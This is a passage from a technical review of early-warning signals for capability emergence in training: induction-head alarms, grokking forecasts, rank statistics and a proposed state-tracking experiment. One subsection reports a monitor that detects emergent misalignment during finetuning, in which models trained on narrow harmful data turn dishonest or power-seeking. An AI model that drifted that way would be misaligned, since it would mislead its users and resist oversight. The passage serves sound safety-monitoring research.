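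Howe's intervals ran from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs. They were 300 steps wide, much narrower than the 1,750-step range of the 30 emergence times. Howe notes that this test was not blind. Intervals calibrated on the loss threshold also contained the events, but gave only 50 steps of warning.

### Fixed rules on new configurations

Howe next tested whether the rule would work on new runs. In these *blind tests*, Howe fixed every number in the rule and published it before training the runs, then scored each run once.

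| What changed | Events inside the interval | False alarms | Rank correlation | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 0.988 | 1,012 steps |
| New language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 0.952 | 987.5 steps |

The alarm came before the event in all 20 successful runs. Howe had expected the fixed delay to be the weakest part of the rule, because fitted thresholds had failed to transfer in the grokking experiments. But the changes were fairly mild. The model's width increased from 256 to 320, and the density of repetition fell from 0.75 to 0.6. The new language had different probabilities for which token follows which, but they came from the same kind of generator. The current token was therefore still enough to predict the next one outside the repeated passages.

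### A language built to cause false alarms

The alarm had not gone off in the blocked runs, partly because previous-token heads had no use except in copying. Howe therefore built a language in which predicting the next token required one bit of information about the previous token as well as the current one. This made previous-token heads useful even in models that could never learn to copy.

The original alarm went off in all ten blocked runs in this language, between steps 650 and 4,400. It had detected a real component that the model was using for something else.

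To fix this, Howe raised an alarm only when the previous-token score and an early rise in copy advantage both passed their thresholds at the same evaluation. Early copying alone had also caused brief false alarms in two of ten runs. The combination caused no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten successful runs, it ranked the emergence times perfectly, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. Howe had chosen this combination before starting the runs.

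It is less clear what determined when these alarms went off. The combined alarm goes off only when the slower of its two signals passes its threshold. In the blocked runs, the previous-token score had always passed its threshold by step 4,400. Across Howe's experiments, every valid alarm came at least 74% of the way to the event, so an alarm with a lead time of 1,900 steps came no earlier than about step 5,400. If previous-token heads formed equally early in the successful runs, early copying probably determined the alarm time in most of them. But early copying had given no information about timing in the simpler language, so the signal that best predicts timing may depend on the training data, even for the same circuit.

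Two earlier attempts to build such a language failed. One language was impossible to learn, so previous-token heads did not help. The other contained so much other structure that the models had not learned induction by the end of training. Changing the data to make a precursor useful may therefore also delay the capability.

### From a fixed delay to a proportional rule

Howe then halved the learning rate, which made the delay between alarm and event 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A typical delay would then be about 2,200 steps, so the fixed interval would have ended more than 1,000 steps before the event.

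Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to emergence. The median was 0.843, half the runs fell between 0.825 and 0.865, and the full range was 0.739 to 0.898. Turning this around gives

emergence time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time.

Howe set the interval at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. This is almost exactly the full range of the 80 runs, since 1/0.898 is 1.114 and 1/0.739 is 1.353.

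Howe couldn't test the rule on the runs used to derive it, and so trained five more at a new learning rate. All five events fell inside the interval, at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm time, and new blocked runs raised no false alarms.

A simple slowdown would explain some of this regularity. If a lower learning rate stretches every stage of training equally, a signal with a fixed place in the sequence will always appear after the same fraction of the total time. In the equations of Forner and colleagues, for example, the learning rate affects how fast a model moves along its path but not the path itself. A slowdown less easily explains why the fraction was similar in both kinds of language, especially since the alarm was different in the second. Howe has no established explanation for the value of 0.84 but hypothesizes that circuits compete for the gradient.

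The proportional rule is also much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 6,325 to 6,625 | 300 steps |
| Proportional rule | 6,105 to 7,480 | 1,375 steps |
| Range of all 30 runs, with no alarm needed | 5,650 to 7,400 | 1,750 steps |

The proportional rule therefore adds little once many runs of a configuration have finished. It is more useful before any run of a new configuration has finished, because it predicts the event to within about 10%.

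A few completed runs could make the forecast more precise. For the same alarm, the ratios in the last blind test would place the event between steps 6,380 and 6,743. That range is probably too narrow because it comes from only five runs, but it suggests that much of the width of the proportional rule's interval comes from differences between configurations. A forecaster could start with the proportional rule, then switch to a narrower interval after measuring the ratio in several runs of the same configuration.

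### What the counts can support

Howe describes the false-alarm rates as "certified" because the combined alarm stayed silent in all 33 blocked runs across the experiments. That result still leaves room for a substantial error rate. If the true rate were *f*, the chance of 33 silent runs would be (1 − *f*)<sup>33</sup>. This equals 5% when *f* is 8.7%, so 8.7% is a one-sided 95% upper bound. The same reasoning gives lower bounds for coverage:

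| Result | 95% bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| No false alarms in 33 blocked runs | at most 8.7% |
| No false alarms in 10 blocked runs in the harder language | at most 26% |
| 15 of 15 events inside the interval | at least 82% |
| 10 of 10 | at least 74% |
| 9 of 10 | at least 61% |
| 5 of 5 | at least 55% |

The last blind test is therefore compatible with a rule that misses almost half of all events. It was also easy to pass, because the five ratios spanned 0.066 and the interval was 0.25 wide.

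These bounds only apply to new runs that resemble the ones Howe tested. The previous-token alarm, for example, had no false alarms in 21 blocked runs in the simpler languages, which would give an upper bound of 13%, but it raised false alarms in all ten in the harder language. More runs in the simpler languages would have lowered the bound without revealing the problem, so the variety of negative runs matters at least as much as their number.

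### The order of events in public checkpoints

Howe also checked whether previous-token heads come first in models trained by others, starting with five Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters. At 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was already 0.37, while the induction score was 0.019 and the copy advantage was 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint examined, the induction score was 0.93 and the copy advantage was 9.7 nats.

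In all five Pythia models, the jump in copying first appeared at the step 1,000 checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens. The previous checkpoint was at step 512, so the models could have learned to copy at any point in the nearly 500 steps between them. The models share a batch size and context length, which may be why they all jumped at about the same point.

The smallest Pythia model later lost part of the ability. Its induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

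Howe then applied the same thresholds to two generations of OLMo. After 8 billion tokens, the first-generation model had a previous-token score of 0.43 but a copy advantage of only 0.71 nats, and it passed the test after 12 billion. After 1 billion tokens, OLMo 2 had a previous-token score of 0.22 and a copy advantage of −0.14 nats. It passed at the next checkpoint examined, after 21 billion. These results support the same order of events.

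Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out of their study because its earliest checkpoints, at about 4 billion tokens, probably came after induction heads had formed. Howe's result for the first-generation model suggests that the heads had not fully formed by 8 billion tokens, at least by the 2-nat criterion. They could already have started to form, since the model had some copy advantage.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters through ten checkpoints each and found a different order. OLMoE is a version of OLMo that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

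| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least 30 previous-token heads | 6 billion tokens | 117 billion | 20 billion |

By these criteria, previous-token heads appear at the same time as induction heads or long after them. But the mechanism can work with one previous-token head rather than 30. The simultaneous appearances also reflect the choice of checkpoints. For Pythia, Xu had none between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and the first public checkpoint of OLMoE is at 20 billion. The results don't contradict Howe's, but they show that a claim about which component appears first means little without a threshold and closely spaced measurements.

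Which heads do the copying can also change. Only about a third of the induction heads that Xu found at the start or the end of this process were present at both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads gave the correct token more than 150 times the baseline attention, but this later fell to three times or less. Tracking only heads chosen from a finished model could miss the early ones, so a monitor should record the highest score among all heads, as Howe did.

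Xu proposes another early signal, the number of independent directions that a head's output uses. In one Pythia head, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, but the head did not pass the test for induction until 6.3 billion. The number also rose before the head passed the test in all ten induction heads that Xu examined. However, Xu chose these heads because they were induction heads in the finished models, and heads with other functions can also score highly, so the results do not show how often the signal gives false alarms.

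### Independent support and remaining limits

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, partly check Howe's blocked runs using ordinary text. They trained two-layer transformers with 3 million parameters and varied how much the loss weighted certain tokens, mainly those that completed a pair of words already seen in the passage. They used weights of 0, 1, 2 and 4 and trained four models with each.

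At weight 0, induction heads almost never formed. Higher weights made them form sooner and in greater numbers. Models trained normally usually had one, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. In this respect, the small models trained on ordinary text behaved more like those in Howe's simpler language, where blocking induction also kept previous-token heads from forming. Larger models might use previous-token heads for other purposes, as the models in Howe's harder language did.

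Other studies also found internal changes before performance improved. Barez and colleagues cite models in which attention to grammatical structure appeared before scores on a grammar test rose, and others in which circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau. But they warn that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism, choose a signal and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. Howe's blind tests avoid this problem when predicting the timing of each run, although the choice of precursor still came from earlier studies of finished models.

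Howe's single-author preprint appears to have no independent replication or published criticism. The scored forecasts cover only one capability, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages, and each blind test changed only one or two aspects of the configuration. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository instead of registering them with a third party. Authors can set the dates of such records themselves, so the evidence that a prediction came before its result depends on when the repository was publicly updated.

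Howe also acknowledges that the method would be hard to apply to the largest models. Developers usually train one only once, so they have no set of similar runs for calibration and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms. For most capabilities, they also don't know which circuit to watch. Small models are cheap enough to train repeatedly. Howe ran all of these experiments on a single consumer graphics card, so another group could repeat them at low cost.

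## Grokking and general-purpose signals: warnings that failed when tested

Howe could monitor a known circuit for induction. Where no such circuit is known, researchers have looked for warnings in quantities that can be measured in any training run, such as the size of the weights or the spread of the activations. Many of these quantities change before or during a sudden improvement, but few have given a usable warning once someone counted the false alarms or changed the training method.

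### How grokking works

A model *groks* when it fits its training examples early but learns to answer new ones only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied this in one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The models trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. Test accuracy rose to almost 100% only after around 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training data.

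Zhang and Li's permutation runs had no fixed training set to memorize, so a signal that tracks the change from memorizing to generalizing might have nothing to detect in them.

Barez and colleagues describe one explanation of grokking, in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing circuit. *Weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, favours the generalizing circuit because that circuit gives the right answers with smaller weights. This explanation also led to the correct prediction that a model can go back to memorizing, which researchers call ungrokking.

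Nanda's team worked out the algorithm that the finished model uses. It places each number on a circle with 113 points, so adding 100 and 50 means turning by 100/113 of a circle and then by 50/113. The result is one full turn plus 37/113, which is the position of 37, the correct answer. The model scores each possible answer *c* by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which is highest when *c* is the right sum. On a single circle, neighbouring answers can score almost the same. The model therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different values of *k*, called *key frequencies*. The right answer scores highest on all five, while a wrong answer that comes close on one falls behind on others.

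Nanda and colleagues used this to build two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the model's output, so it falls as the generalizing circuit improves. *Excluded loss* is the training loss after removing those frequencies, so it rises as the model relies less on memorized answers.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
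| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The model builds the generalizing circuit over thousands of epochs while test loss barely changes. Test accuracy jumps when weight decay removes the memorized answers.

This important result revealed hidden progress but didn't provide a forecast. An observer at epoch 5,000 could not have computed either measure, because both used the five frequencies found in the finished model. Nanda and colleagues also had no rule for how far the measures must move before the jump, and they left predicting its timing to future work.

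### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for a warning that required no knowledge of the algorithm. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and on multiplying two permutations from S<sub>5</sub>, a word problem with only two updates. In one addition run, the model fitted its training pairs within 300 steps but took about 7,000 to generalize.

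Researchers noticed that the training loss oscillated early in runs that later generalized. To measure this, they removed the smooth trend from the loss over the first 400 steps and calculated the variance of what remained for many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. A map of the variance resembled a map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps, so they suggested using the oscillations to stop unpromising runs early.

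The method predicts whether a model will grok, but not when. The comparison was also between configurations, so the oscillations may add little to a prediction based on the learning rate and weight decay. Training stopped at 10,000 steps, so some of the runs that seemed to fail might have generalized with more training.

### Forecasts on 466 grokking runs

Howe scored forecasts on transformers learning modular arithmetic and on simple networks learning to recognize handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The digit runs follow *Omnigrok* (2022), which showed that grokking isn't limited to algorithmic tasks and explained it through the *weight norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A network with a very large norm can fit its training data but does badly on new data. If a network starts training with such a norm, it memorizes quickly but generalizes only after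 the norm has slowly fallen. Constraining the norm almost eliminates this delay.

Anyone who knows the norm at which such networks generalize can therefore estimate when a run will reach it. For example, if weight decay alone changes the weights, shrinking them by 0.01% at each step, the norm halves in about 6,900 steps. However, *ILDR* (2026) reports that the shift in norm typically comes at or after the transition. Both can be true of different parts of the curve. In Nanda's main run, the squared weights fell gradually while the circuit formed and sharply during cleanup, so only the gradual decline came early enough to be a warning.

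Forecasting worked well within one regime. On MNIST, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60% of the grokking delay. It raised no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. The median warning was 18,000 steps on further runs, for which Howe had registered predictions in advance.

The results changed when Howe fitted the forecasters on ordinary runs only and tested them on runs with an altered training method. Some alterations held the weight norm at a chosen value, and others pushed the network toward particular internal representations. Across the benchmark, such alterations changed the time of generalization by up to a factor of about 100. The median warning from the weight norm fell to zero steps. The combined forecaster, which had been the best at avoiding false alarms, also failed. A simpler probe that measured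 only the content of the network's representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning.

The combined forecaster failed because of the same features that had helped it avoid false alarms. To avoid false alarms, a forecaster has to learn when a promising signal won't be followed by generalization, and in ordinary runs the weight norm is a good guide. Suppose that ordinary runs only generalize with a norm between 20 and 30. A forecaster can then prevent many false alarms by ignoring any signal that appears when the norm is outside that range. But if an experimenter holds the norm at 40 and the network still generalizes, the forecaster ignores a correct signal until it is too late. The content probe doesn't use the norm, so it avoids this problem but is more likely to give false alarms on runs that look promising and never generalize.

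Howe partly solved this by pairing the content probe with a range of norms taken from earlier experiments on the mechanism, instead of a range fitted to the ordinary runs. The pair gave 12,400 steps of warning, or 53% of the delay, and missed no events. But the range came from the papers that introduced the interventions, so this isn't an independent test of whether knowing the mechanism makes a forecaster robust.

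Other attempts failed more completely. Thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and MNIST in either direction. On arithmetic, no forecaster could keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5%, because some negative runs developed the internal structure for generalizing but still could not generalize. Those runs showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before generalizing. A parity alarm for permutation tracking would have the same problem.

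One probe that needed no labels seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a confirmation test it raised false alarms in new runs that had learned the wrong structure. A run-by-run check showed that it had mostly detected the intervention rather than the coming generalization. An intervention can change both the activations and the time at which a network generalizes, so a probe that only detects altered runs can appear to predict generalization.

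In one case, Howe tuned a forecaster's false-alarm limit with only one negative run, which produced a useless rule. The later experiments required at least five negative runs on each side of every split. Even five are few, since a forecaster that raises no alarm in all five could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 45% (the 95% upper bound). The paper summarizes the grokking experiments in about a page and puts the full protocol in a code repository, so readers can't assess them as easily as the induction results.

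### Long warnings that don't give a date

Several other papers from 2026 report that a signal changes well before grokking. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) followed a quantity called the commutator defect in 13 runs on SCAN, a task in which models translate simple commands into sequences of actions. Twelve runs grokked, and in 11 of them the defect rose first. The lead times fitted the formula

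lead = 0.149 × (grokking time)<sup>1.18</sup>, with R² = 0.99.

A high R² is easy to achieve here because lead time is grokking time minus alarm time, so grokking time appears on both sides of the formula. The formula also gives impossible lead times for slow runs. For a run that groks after 115,000 steps, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

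A forecaster has to predict the time of grokking from the time of the alarm, which is much harder. At the highest learning rate, the alarm came at about step 800 and grokking at 1,700. At the lowest, they came at about 3,000 and 115,000. The alarm time varies by a factor of four and the grokking time by a factor of 68, so a small error in the alarm time would cause a large error in the predicted grokking time. The learning rate also predicts much of this variation. Only one run failed to grok, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

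Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that requires no labels. It comes from attaching a simple clustering model to the activations and following its precision β, which is high when the clusters are tight. Clusters can begin to separate once β exceeds

β<sub>c</sub> = 1 / (the largest variance of the activations in any direction).

In a grokking run, β crossed this value within about 40 steps, and by step 100 the signal showed that the model was on the long plateau, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy moved. But the plateau's length was proportional to (weight decay)<sup>−1.23</sup>, so halving the weight decay made it about 2.3 times as long, and none of three runs without weight decay escaped. On Yang's account, a model can stay on the plateau almost indefinitely after the crossing. The crossing is therefore a very early sign, but it is little help in predicting when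 the model will grok.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) comes closer to a proper test. It includes runs that didn't grok, uses new seeds and reports lead times together with false-alarm rates, because lowering the threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The test set had five runs that grokked and 12 that didn't. Even with no false alarms in those 12 runs, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 22%. The 17 runs also came from only four seeds, so they must differ in configuration too, and the detector may partly be detecting settings that favour grokking.

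### Stages found after the fact

The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures how broad a basin the model's weights lie in. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε<sup>λ</sup>. For a model with one weight *w* and loss *w*², these weights span a width of 2ε<sup>1/2</sup>, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2ε<sup>1/4</sup> and λ is 1/4. Making ε 16 times smaller cuts the first width to a quarter but the second only to a half. A lower coefficient means a broader basin, which usually goes with a simpler solution.

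In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues followed this coefficient through the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages, placing the boundaries where the coefficient's curve levelled off. In the first stage the model learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second it learned longer patterns. It began to form previous-token heads in the third, completed the induction circuit in the fourth, and converged in the fifth. The training loss showed few of these boundaries.

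Howe classes this work as retrospective. An observer can recognize a turning point only after the curve has turned, and Hoogland and colleagues needed separate tests of behaviour and attention to determine what the model learned in each stage. The boundary before the third stage precedes the completed induction circuit, so it might still help predict induction, but checking this would require many seeds and some models that never learn induction. The theory also assumes that the weights have settled at a point where the gradient is zero, which isn't generally true during training.

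In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded 14 statistics of the weights, such as their norm and variance, in 40 runs per task that differed only in seed. They modeled these measurements with a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence of measurements as moves between a few unseen states. On modular addition, the fastest runs went directly from the first state to one with low loss, while slower runs passed through extra states, which Hu and colleagues call detours. After memorizing, the fast runs had an intermediate drop in weight norm, and the slow runs had a smaller or larger one.

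They then predicted how long each run took to converge from the share of its checkpoints in each state:

| Task | R² | Did seeds take different routes? |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.977 | yes |
| Modular addition, stabilized | 0.514 | no |
| Sparse parity | 0.961 | yes |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.094 | no |
| CIFAR-100, destabilized | 0.905 | yes |
| MNIST | 0.049 | no |

Hu and colleagues state that they are not predicting convergence from earlier steps, although these numbers look like excellent forecasts. The shares cover the whole run, including the part after the model has converged. If every run has 100 checkpoints and enters its final state on converging, a run with 30 checkpoints in that state must have converged at about checkpoint 70, so the convergence time can be calculated from the share after the run ends.

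Part of the method could be used for forecasting, because the routes split early. In the destabilized CIFAR-100 runs, 29 of the 40 left the first state by one route and converged after 3,530 steps on average, while 12 left by another and took 7,260 (at least one run took both). A forecaster could wait until a run leaves the first state, then adjust the estimate of when it will converge. Nobody has tested how accurate such forecasts would be, and the published procedure would need changes for use during training because it standardizes each statistic with data from up to the first 1,000 checkpoints.

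Hu and colleagues stabilized training by adding layer normalization, which keeps activations at a steady scale, and using smaller batches. The models then learned modular addition about 30 times faster and the differences between seeds vanished, so a forecaster that did well on the original runs would have had almost nothing left to predict.

### Rank statistics against a held-out loss

Researchers also monitor how many directions a model's activations use. One common measure, RankMe, starts with the singular values σ<sub>k</sub>, which show how far the activations extend in each direction, and divides each by their total to give a share *p*<sub>k</sub>. Then

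RankMe = exp(−Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> log *p*<sub>k</sub>).

RankMe is 10 if ten directions have equal shares, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly the whole share. Work on image models had suggested that a falling RankMe means the model's representations are degrading.

In experiments that continued training a 600-million-parameter model, Wang (2026) found that this rule can fail for language models (*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*). When training repeated the same eight examples, loss on held-out text was 75% higher than in healthy runs. A related measure, the effective rank, nearly doubled from 175 to 329, so if falling rank were the warning sign, the worst model would have looked the healthiest. When the learning rate was too high, a version of RankMe fell as expected. The exact definition of rank also matters. On the middle layer of an undamaged model, RankMe was 120 while the effective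 rank was 1.06, because a single direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance.

To test for early warning, Wang trained three seeds normally for 300 steps, then copied each into one healthy branch and three damaged ones. The alarm combined five statistics, including the rank measures, and could be triggered by either a rise or a fall. For each seed, Wang set the thresholds using the healthy branches of the other two. The competing alarm used only the loss on held-out text.

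| Change at step 300 | Delay of the loss alarm | Delay of the combined alarm | Lead over the loss, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 15 times higher | 10 steps | 10–20 steps | 0, −10, −10 |
| Eight examples repeated | 20–30 steps | 20–30 steps | +10, −10, 0 |
| Switch to maths problems, with a higher learning rate | 10 steps | 20–60 steps | −10, −20, −50 |

The combined alarm detected every kind of damage but went off before the loss alarm in only one of nine cases, by a single measurement interval. It also went off in all three healthy branches, where the loss alarm did not. Healthy seeds differed from one another by more than each varied over time, so the normal range for a third seed could not be inferred from two others. The direction of the change did help identify the kind of damage.

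This result is strong evidence against using these statistics as an early warning of damage, but it applies only partly to emergence. Damage raised the held-out loss almost immediately, so any other signal had little time to appear first. Before a capability emerges, the loss may stay flat for thousands of steps, which gives an internal signal more time. The false alarms are a more relevant reason for caution about emergence, because they came from ordinary differences between seeds.

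### An accurate monitor with no lead time

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect *emergent misalignment*. This happens when training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They found directions in the model's activations that correspond to seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, and measured how far the model had moved along each one. Their monitor used these seven measurements to predict the share of misaligned answers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous when the measured share exceeded 6%.

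On 468 checkpoints from datasets not used for calibration, the monitor missed four of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged five of 251 safe ones. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint higher than a randomly chosen safe one, was 0.989. But in the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four, so the median lead time was zero steps.

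Both results can hold because most checkpoints are easy to classify. Each run had 13 checkpoints, and in the dangerous runs an average of about nine were already past the threshold. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at the fifth checkpoint and the monitor first flags it at the sixth. The monitor has classified 12 of 13 checkpoints correctly, an accuracy of 92%, but its warning came one checkpoint too late.

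A signal *correlates* with an event if its values differ before and after the event, or if it changes earlier in runs where the event comes earlier. It *warns* of the event only if it changes beforehand and rarely changes that way in runs where the event never comes. Accuracy over checkpoints and R² over whole runs measure only correlation, as did the rank correlation used for Howe's training-loss rule. Nghiem and colleagues accordingly recommend their monitor mainly as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioural test. All five of the monitor's false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so checkpoint accuracy counted some early warnings as errors.

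The monitor's thresholds also transferred less well than its rankings. The original runs trained only a small set of added weights. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the monitor to runs that updated all the weights, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, a monitor calibrated on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on runs of the 14-billion-parameter model reduced the share missed to 16%.

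## Designing a forecast for deep state tracking from training logs

No published study appears to forecast, within a single training run, when a model will begin to track state. The equations of Forner and colleagues come closest, but they give every run of a configuration the same forecast. Their predicted rise in accuracy is also slightly early, because the calculation fixes the spread of the model's output scores at its starting value, while the actual spread grows during training.

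### How the existing signals compare

In this table, a signal was "tested in advance" if researchers fixed the rule before scoring it on new runs. Lead times are medians.

| Source | Capability and signal | Leads or coincides | Lead time | Runs with the event | Negatives | Tested in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe | Induction: previous-token score | leads | 975 steps | 30 | 15 | yes, on 25 more runs |
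| Howe | Induction: training loss | coincides | 50 steps | 30 | not reported | no |
| Howe | Induction, harder language: previous-token score and early copying | leads | 1,900 steps | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Howe | Grokking on digits: several signals | leads | 10,400 steps | not reported | at least 5 per split | yes, with a lead of 18,000 steps |
| *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics* | Grokking on modular addition: irregular changes in output probabilities | leads, with many false alarms | 1,068 steps | 5 | 12 | yes, on new seeds |
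| Nghiem and colleagues | Emergent misalignment: movement along trait directions | coincides | 0 steps | 24 | 12 | yes, on new datasets |
| Naidu and colleagues | Addition: probe for the carry | leads | not reported | 1 per plot | none | no |
| Li and colleagues | Permutations: parity accuracy | leads with one of two algorithms | not reported | 2 | none | no |
| Zhang and Li | Permutations (S<sub>5</sub>): coset stages in recurrent networks | leads | not reported | 3 | 3 censored | no |

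The two state-tracking rows have no measured lead time and no runs built to fail. Induction has the strongest evidence.

The modular addition result shows why a lead time means little without a false-alarm rate. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics* follows the probabilities that a model gives to the correct answers on 100 training examples. It fits a linear rule to how their distribution changes over a short window, and raises an alarm when the rule fits at least ten times worse than usual in two consecutive windows. The alarm detected four of the five runs that grokked, but it also went off in six of the 12 that didn't. A looser alarm rule detected all five with a longer lead time of 1,774 steps, but raised false alarms in 11 of the 12. On another set of seeds, the original alarm rule raised almost no alarms.

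### A task and four events

Nobody has run the following design. It trains transformers on the word problem on S<sub>5</sub>, in which they read 64 random permutations and give the state after each one. Training starts from random weights and draws new sequences throughout. Each sequence opens with a start symbol, which avoids the problem that Zhang and Li's models had when the first two updates were identical.

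Twelve layers would be a reasonable starting point. The line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted for A<sub>5</sub> gives about 55 updates for 12 layers. Outcomes at 12 layers also seem to vary. Three of Zhang and Li's 12-layer transformers failed on S<sub>5</sub>, while another reached 90.5% accuracy. A pilot would have to confirm that some seeds succeed and others fail within the planned training time. There would be little to forecast if they all succeeded at about the same step, and if they all failed, the experimenter could add layers or train longer.

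GRUs would take less compute, and two of three learned S<sub>5</sub>. But they have no attention heads to monitor, and new stages can spread across all positions too quickly to give much warning.

Each run has up to four events, one each when the exact frontier reaches 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates at 95% accuracy. These depths suit the associative algorithm, which needs two, three, four and five rounds of merging to reach them. With 2,000 test sequences, the standard error at 95% accuracy is about half a percentage point.

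An event counts only if the frontier reaches the required depth and stays at or above it for a further 10% of the steps taken to reach it. This excludes brief peaks like those in Li and Sreedhar's small model. The event's date is still the first step at which the frontier reached that depth.

Depth matters because the same run can succeed at one depth and fail at another. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on S<sub>5</sub> sequences of one to 16 updates. After 40,000 steps, it could solve sequences of up to six updates but was at chance on those with 12 or more. Such a run would have an event at depth 4 and none at depth 16.

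The four events depend on one another. The frontier can't reach depth 8 without passing depth 4, and a run that is slow to reach depth 4 will probably be slow to reach depth 8. A forecaster also can't assume a useful gap between the events. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025), models were given every one-step transition between the corners of a cube and had to work out the result of two to five steps. Five steps took no more training to learn than two. If state tracking behaved the same way, success at depth 4 would give almost no warning of success at depth 8.

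### What each indicator could miss

A good set of negative runs would include models that learn the indicator for some other reason. The table lists one kind of blocked run for each of four candidates.

| Indicator | Runs it could miss | Blocked runs that could cause false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Success at lower depths | those that pass several depths almost at once | models with too few layers, which stop at a shallow depth |
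| Parity or coset accuracy | those that learn parity and state together | models trained to report only parity, or only one object's position |
| State probe at each layer | those that store the state in a form the probe can't read | models that receive the previous state as an input |
| Attention to the positions an associative scan needs | those that merge spans of other lengths | models trained to give the product of only the last four updates |

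In the associative algorithm, each position attends one position back in the first layer, then two, four, eight and 16 back in later layers. Li and colleagues found that attention in the later layers of trained associative models narrowed to a similar tree-like pattern. A model that only has to multiply the last four updates needs the links one and two positions back, but not the longer ones. An alarm based on the short links would therefore go off for this model, even though the model will never track 16 updates. An alarm for depth 16 should be based on attention eight positions back, where the last merge gets its information.

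In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a linear probe recovered a running count at every layer tested. Changing the activations along the probe's direction almost never changed the model's answer, but replacing the whole final-layer state with one from another prompt did. The training log should therefore include occasional patching tests as well as probes.

The effect of patching can also reverse during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports this in three sizes of Pythia on a task where the model completes a date range with a later year. Replacing the activation for the starting year with one from a matched prompt raised the score by 0.08 to 0.32 at step 1,000, but lowered it by 0.67 to 0.74 in the finished models. Someone who chose the expected direction from a finished model would have misread the early checkpoints. The 410-million-parameter model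 was already above chance when its effect had the opposite sign from the finished model's, so accuracy alone didn't reveal the reversal.

An alarm could require two indicators to pass their thresholds at the same evaluation, as Howe's did in the harder language. For depth 16, the indicators might be attention eight positions back and accuracy just beyond the frontier, with the accuracy threshold set above the parity level. Models that multiply only four updates should fail the attention test, and those that learn only parity should fail the accuracy test.

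A forecaster's negative examples should include models with the same architecture as the positive ones. In the code experiments of Siems and colleagues, for example, linear recurrent networks succeeded where transformers failed, so a rule that only distinguished the two architectures could score perfectly when tested on both.

### One run gives one event

Suppose five runs each have 1,000 evaluations before the event at depth 16. That gives 5,000 rows of data but only five event times. Successive evaluations are also very similar, so having more of them doesn't add independent evidence. Wang states the rule as "a trajectory is one observation" and calculates differences only between runs.

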